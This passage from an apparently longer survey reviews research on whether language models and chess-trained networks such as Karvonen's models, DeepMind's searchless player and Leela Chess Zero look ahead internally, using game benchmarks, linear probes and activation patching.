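In a harder version, they added 5 to every number, so the winning total became 30. They counted how often each model chose an optimal move against a perfect opponent, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also checked how often the models' reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe.

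| Model (high reasoning effort) | Optimal moves, ordinary game | Optimal moves, numbers plus 5 | Reasoning names tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 41% |

Four of the six models played at least as well when the game was disguised, so they weren't just recalling pictures of the board. They may still have recognised the game and recalled strategy, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mentioned tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning and still played almost perfectly. The models also wrote more when the disguise was harder, and a model that has to answer immediately can't compensate this way.

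GPT-OSS showed clearer signs of relying on familiar positions. In the ordinary game, it failed to give a legal move in 8 of 100 games against the perfect opponent and in 23 against a weaker one. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that are rare in training data.

An optimal move isn't always an achievement, however. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) examines models trained on tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning, which wrote out plans before moving. In one example, the model plays O in this position:

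```
O O X
X X .
. O X
```

The model wrote that the right-hand edge would force a win, and the paper counts the move as optimal. But X can win on either of the two empty squares, so O has already lost and both moves are equally good. In the paper's other example, the model misdescribed the board but still chose an optimal move, though four of the six legal moves there keep the draw. The paper concludes that the models were using features of the prompt rather than searching, and neither of these moves is evidence of search.

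### Direct answers at different depths

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, come closest to testing how well a model plays without reasoning as the number of plies required changes. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 200 positions from each of four games: ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants with larger boards or different winning shapes. The positions were balanced across five types: taking a win, blocking one, creating two threats, preventing two threats, and choosing a good square when no tactic applies. The first four types match the one- to four-ply tasks described earlier.

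The model's reasoning mode clearly improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. In the variants, it made little difference or lowered accuracy. Reasoning may have helped the model recall known strategy for the familiar game, or the variants may have been too hard for a model of this size.

The original model may have written some analysis even in direct mode, because both modes used the same prompt, which allowed step-by-step reasoning before the move. The comparison therefore doesn't cleanly separate immediate play from reasoned play. Sha and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the model on answers that contained only a move, and these are better examples of immediate play. Fine-tuning raised accuracy, especially on positions from the training set, where the model could rely on memory.

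The main results combine all five types of position. Separate scores would be more useful, because a model that only takes wins and makes blocks should do well on the first two types and no better than guessing on the rest. Sha and colleagues include a simple program that plays this way among their opponents, and cite earlier work that found language models play tic-tac-toe about as well as it does.

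A stricter test could combine these positions with Rada and Lisý's disguise. In the number game, the example with two opposite corners becomes one where the first player holds 2 and 8, the second holds 5, and the second is to move. Any remaining odd number draws, while 4 or 6 loses. A researcher could ask the model for a number without reasoning, then change the numbers and the winning total to make recall less likely. If the model kept choosing safe numbers, it would be much harder to attribute its success to a habit of playing in corners or a memorised tip about edges.

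## Networks trained for chess and what happens inside them

OpenAI never released the weights of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so outsiders can't check whether it looks ahead internally. Researchers have instead studied networks trained on chess, whose internal values they can read and change. Unlike general-purpose models, these networks devote all their capacity to one game, and the strongest receive the current position directly instead of a list of moves. They show what a network can do without writing out any reasoning, but a general-purpose model may not have learned to do any of it.

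### Networks that learned from game records

In an early example, *The Chess Transformer* (Noever, Ciolino and Kalin, 2020) fine-tuned a general-purpose model, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, on 2.8 million games in PGN. The model wrote plausible openings, but about 10% of its moves were illegal. At that rate, only about one game in 70 would reach 40 moves without an illegal one, so the team added a program to filter out illegal moves during live play. In one sample game, the model follows a known line of the Sicilian Defence for eight moves, then has White capture on e6 with a rook, although neither white rook can reach that square. A bishop could have made the capture.

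Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two much smaller networks from scratch on 16 million Lichess games. The networks read PGN one character at a time and were trained only to predict the next character, without being given the rules.

| | 8-layer network | 16-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 50 million |
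| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against Stockfish level 0 | 46% | 64% |
| Squares a probe identifies correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Same probe on an untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Players a probe classes correctly as weak or strong | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Same probe on an untrained network | 70.2% | 69.3% |

The scores count a draw as half a win. If Stockfish's level 0 plays at about 1300, the scores correspond to ratings of roughly 1270 and 1400. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth move, so the networks weren't replaying stored games. Davis and Sukthankar (2024) describe another chess-trained language model that makes legal moves 97.7% of the time and regularly plays thirty full moves before making an illegal one.

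### Reading the board and the players' skill

A network that makes legal moves this reliably probably keeps track of the pieces. To check, Karvonen used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal values. After each layer, the network holds 512 numbers for the current character. For each square, a probe multiplies those numbers by a table of learned weights and gives a probability for each of 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six piece types on either side):

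$$P_{i,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(A_l W_{i,l})$$

Here *A*<sub>*l*</sub> is the 512 numbers after layer *l*, and *W*<sub>*i*,*l*</sub> is the 512-by-13 table for square *i*. A probe this simple can't compute the board from a list of moves, so if it succeeds, the network has already done most of that computation.

The untrained networks set a high baseline because many squares are empty or hold the same piece in most games. Even 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four positions, and the 8-layer network's 99.1% means more than one in every two positions.

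A second probe could usually classify a player as rated below 1550 or above 2050, although the game records given to the networks didn't include ratings. Estimating players' strength helps a text predictor, because weak and strong players choose different moves.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. Karvonen therefore edited the board inside the network:

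1. The network picks a move, such as pushing the pawn on c2.
2. The probe's weights for "my pawn on c2" give a direction in the network's internal values. Karvonen subtracts a multiple of that direction and leaves the game record unchanged.
3. The network chooses five new moves, and a program checks whether each would be legal if the pawn weren't there.

Only 40.5% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the altered board without the edit, mostly because it often chose moves for the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%, which shows that the network uses this internal board when it chooses a move. However, the edit was imprecise and also made the other pawns less distinct.

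Karvonen changed the skill estimate in a similar way, by adding a "skill vector" to the network's internal values or subtracting it from them. The vector is the average of those values in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak players. The table gives the 16-layer network's score against Stockfish. The unedited network's score differs slightly from the earlier one because Stockfish had a different search limit.

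| Start of the game | Unedited | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After random moves, the skill probe classified 99.4% of the games as played by weak players. Much of the drop in score from 69.6% to 16.7% therefore seems to come from the network imitating weak players when it could have played better. Carlini had offered the same explanation for why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved only half as many puzzles after absurd game histories. Karvonen's result shows that a text predictor trained on game records can behave this way, though it doesn't prove that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did. The added skill didn't restore the full score, so the network may also have tracked the board less well, or some of the positions may already have been lost.

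### The plus sign

Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, investigated how Karvonen's 8-layer network represents check, and found that it relied heavily on the "+" that follows a checking move in PGN. (Their "ChessGPT" is not the model of that name in Tang's puzzle tests.)

In *Checking out models*, Yusuf's team measured how many of the network's moves were legal when the player to move was in check. The share was 99.3% with the check signs in the game record and 57.6% after the team deleted them. The pieces stood on the same squares in both cases, so the network had been relying on the signs to detect check rather than working it out from the board.

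The team then fine-tuned the network on 10,000 games without the sign, and its legal-move rate without the sign rose to 92.2%. Yusuf takes this to mean that the network had to develop a new way to detect checks. But 10,000 games are less than a thousandth of its original training data, so the network may already have represented which squares were under attack and only needed to learn to use that information.

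Any general-purpose model that continues a PGN record can use the same shortcut, so it may answer a check legally without analysing the position to notice the check. A FEN line doesn't mark checks, which could be one more reason why chat models given a FEN line sometimes ignore them.

Yusuf also tested whether the network recognises checkmate, which PGN marks with "#". In 1,000 games that ended in mate, it wrote "#" after the mating move 79.6% of the time, and nearly all its errors were a "+", the sign for check. Telling mate from check requires looking a short way ahead or recognising a familiar mating pattern. However, every position in the test was a mate, so a network that wrote "#" after every check would have scored 100%.

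### DeepMind's chess player without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a far stronger network at Google DeepMind. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. The resulting 15.3 billion examples each contain a position, a move and Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers, learned to predict this estimate from the move and the position written in FEN.

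A program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as play without explicit search, because the program doesn't try out the opponent's replies during the game. The search took place earlier, when Stockfish analysed the training positions. The method resembles Shannon's simplest program but uses a much better scoring rule.

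| Player | Search during play | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |
| DeepMind's largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2224 | 88.6% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | 1755 | 66.5% |

The puzzles came from Lichess, and a player had to find every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the DeepMind network's training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. The results allow a comparison between OpenAI's completion model and the specialist networks, and the model scored about 540 points below DeepMind's network. Their tasks were different, though, because the program around DeepMind's network supplies the legal moves and runs the network about thirty times per turn, whereas a language model has to produce a legal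 move by itself.

Against people, the DeepMind network reached a blitz rating of 2895, the basis for the claim that it plays at grandmaster level. Its lower rating of 2299 against bots may be partly because people resign lost positions while bots play on, and the network often plays aimlessly when it is winning. A mate in three and a mate in five both get the highest possible score, so the network may switch between plans instead of taking the faster mate. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* explains that the program used Stockfish to choose a move whenever the top five moves all looked certain to win, so play in those positions relied on search. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* objects that the researchers asked master-level players to comment on the network's games but didn't test it against them.

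A network without explicit search could in principle still look ahead internally, with successive layers following successive moves. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with equal numbers of parameters. Those with 8 or 32 layers solved 79.5% of puzzles and those with 16 solved 81.3%, while those with 2 or 4 did much worse. This is consistent with some step-by-step calculation, but recognising complicated patterns also takes several layers.

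### Evidence of lookahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. On its own, the network has a Lichess rating of over 2600. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at each one.

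In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 before it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching:

1. They make a small change to the position that alters Leela's preferred move but barely affects a weaker network.
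2. They run Leela on the changed position and save its internal values for one square at one layer, such as h4 at layer 10.
3. They run Leela on the original puzzle, replace only those values with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. They measure how far the probability of the correct first move falls.

A large fall in the log odds of the right move means the replaced values held information the network needed. At layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched every other square except the one they had changed and the one where the first move lands. Patching the most important of these reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

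A second experiment tested attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third ply's landing square back to the first's, here from h4 to g6. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had much less effect. Other heads connect squares according to how particular pieces move. When Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third ply's landing square, so that the network couldn't compute what the piece would do there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

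A probe given the landing square of the first move identified where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

The evidence applies to a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives.

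*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. The signal weakened with distance and was faint by the seventh. Cruz also tested 609 positions where Leela was split between two good moves. Disrupting the third-ply square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, which would be expected if the network were comparing the two lines. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

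### Patterns that span several moves

p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argues that the same results could come from patterns covering several moves. Recognising that a knight sacrifice works when a rook can reach h4 also requires information about h4. Patching that square would then disrupt the pattern, even if the network never worked through the moves one by one. A general procedure for looking ahead should cope with unusual positions, while a stock of patterns should fail when the details are unfamiliar.

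To test this, p.b. gave the Leela network 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. Composers usually design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions differ somewhat from those a chess network learns from. Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas a player who calculates does better on shorter ones. It estimated its chance of winning at only about 40% on the mates it solved and about 30% on those it missed, while a player who had seen a forced mate would be nearly certain of winning.

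One of the Leela researchers replied that these problems were so hard that many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses based on natural-looking moves. The researchers had avoided this in their own puzzle set by excluding any puzzle that a weaker network could solve. The researcher who replied also thought it plausible that lookahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength. According to p.b., the results could also fit a network that mostly recognises patterns and occasionally looks ahead.

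The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Leela represents later moves and uses them to choose the current one, which is lookahead in the sense used here. There is much less evidence that it has a general method for working through moves and replies in any position.

In ordinary puzzles, by contrast, accuracy falls as mates get longer. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. A limit on lookahead would produce such a decline, but so would counting a puzzle as solved only if every move is correct, since longer solutions give more chances to fail.

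### Solutions that the network finds and drops

A network can also find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, removed the contributions of Leela's later layers and had its output stage choose a move from what remained. As more layers were kept, the rating rose slowly, reaching 1117 at layer 11, and the last three layers added more than 1,100 points.

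In 8,648 hard puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the full network didn't. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three lookahead tests on these puzzles and found patterns similar to those in puzzles that Leela solves. The later layers seemed to override the solution because it looked unsafe.

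The researchers then shifted the network's internal values at layer 13 to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the dropped solutions. But in a broader set of puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general bias toward attacking moves, which helps in puzzles.

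This makes a bad move weaker evidence that a general-purpose model did not look ahead. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models had the right answer at a middle layer and later layers replaced it, for instance when the prompt included false examples.

### Tracing one move

Lin and colleagues tried to trace the whole computation behind a move. They replaced each part of the newer Leela network with an approximation made of thousands of "features", only 30 of which are active on a square at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as one that marks squares an enemy rook defends along its row.

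Their main example is a position where White can mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend h7, because a knight on g7 is in the way. The network gave the mate a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues then changed individual features:

| Change inside the network | Probability of the mating move |
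|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Push those features strongly in the opposite direction | 0.7% |
| Copy the "enemy rook defends this" signal from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Erase the signal for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

Copying the rook signal makes the network treat h7 as defended, which would prevent the mate, and the probability falls as expected. Erasing the pawn signal has a stranger effect, since the g2 pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn from the actual board had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes White's position look secure, which biases the network towards cautious moves.

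They also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in many positions. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to assess candidate moves largely separately and at the same time. This doesn't show that it follows the opponent's replies to each move. More relevant evidence comes from a mate in two with the same knight sacrifice on g6, where features for the rook's attack on h4 were active and contributed to the choice of the knight move. This supports Jenner and colleagues' findings with a different method, but it is a single case, and the features only approximate the original network.

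### A language model with a chess network inside

Queen, a model from Princeton University, joins a Leela network to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model with little chess training. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* describes how new connecting layers let the language model use Leela's internal values as it writes. These layers first learned to answer questions about positions, including positions up to eight plies ahead. The model then learned from explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

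In each of seven further rounds, Queen explained the positions after three promising moves. Another language model combined these explanations into one for the original position, and Queen trained on the result. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both on high reasoning settings. Queen writes an explanation before it names its move, so its rating does not measure immediate play.

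The version without Leela was rated 514, but it had not been through the seven rounds, so the fair comparison is with Queen's rating at the same stage, 1782. It lost all 32 of its games, and 514 is only the figure assigned to that result. It received a complete list of the pieces, so it didn't lack information about the position.

A third version kept Leela but skipped the questions about positions. It also lost every game, and its first move avoided a mistake in only 1.3% of tactical positions, compared with 73.9% for the full version at that stage. The language model couldn't use an excellent chess network until it had learned to read the network's values. A general-purpose model might likewise contain chess knowledge that it can't use in conversation.

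### From chess networks to general-purpose models

Leela's results show that 15 layers are enough to represent a line three plies long. Large language models usually have more layers, so depth alone shouldn't prevent them from looking a few plies ahead. But Leela learned from games in which a search program chose the moves, and its design gives every square its own place in the network. A general-purpose model learns mostly from moves played by people, mixed with text on other subjects.

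A model that reads a game record also has to work out the board position before it can look ahead. In Karvonen's 8-layer and 16-layer networks, the probes read the board most accurately after layers 6 and 12, respectively. If general-purpose models are similar, only about the last quarter of their layers would have a fully accurate board, though earlier layers could start from a partial one. This would limit a model less if it repeated the game before answering, as GPT-4o did in dynomight's experiments.
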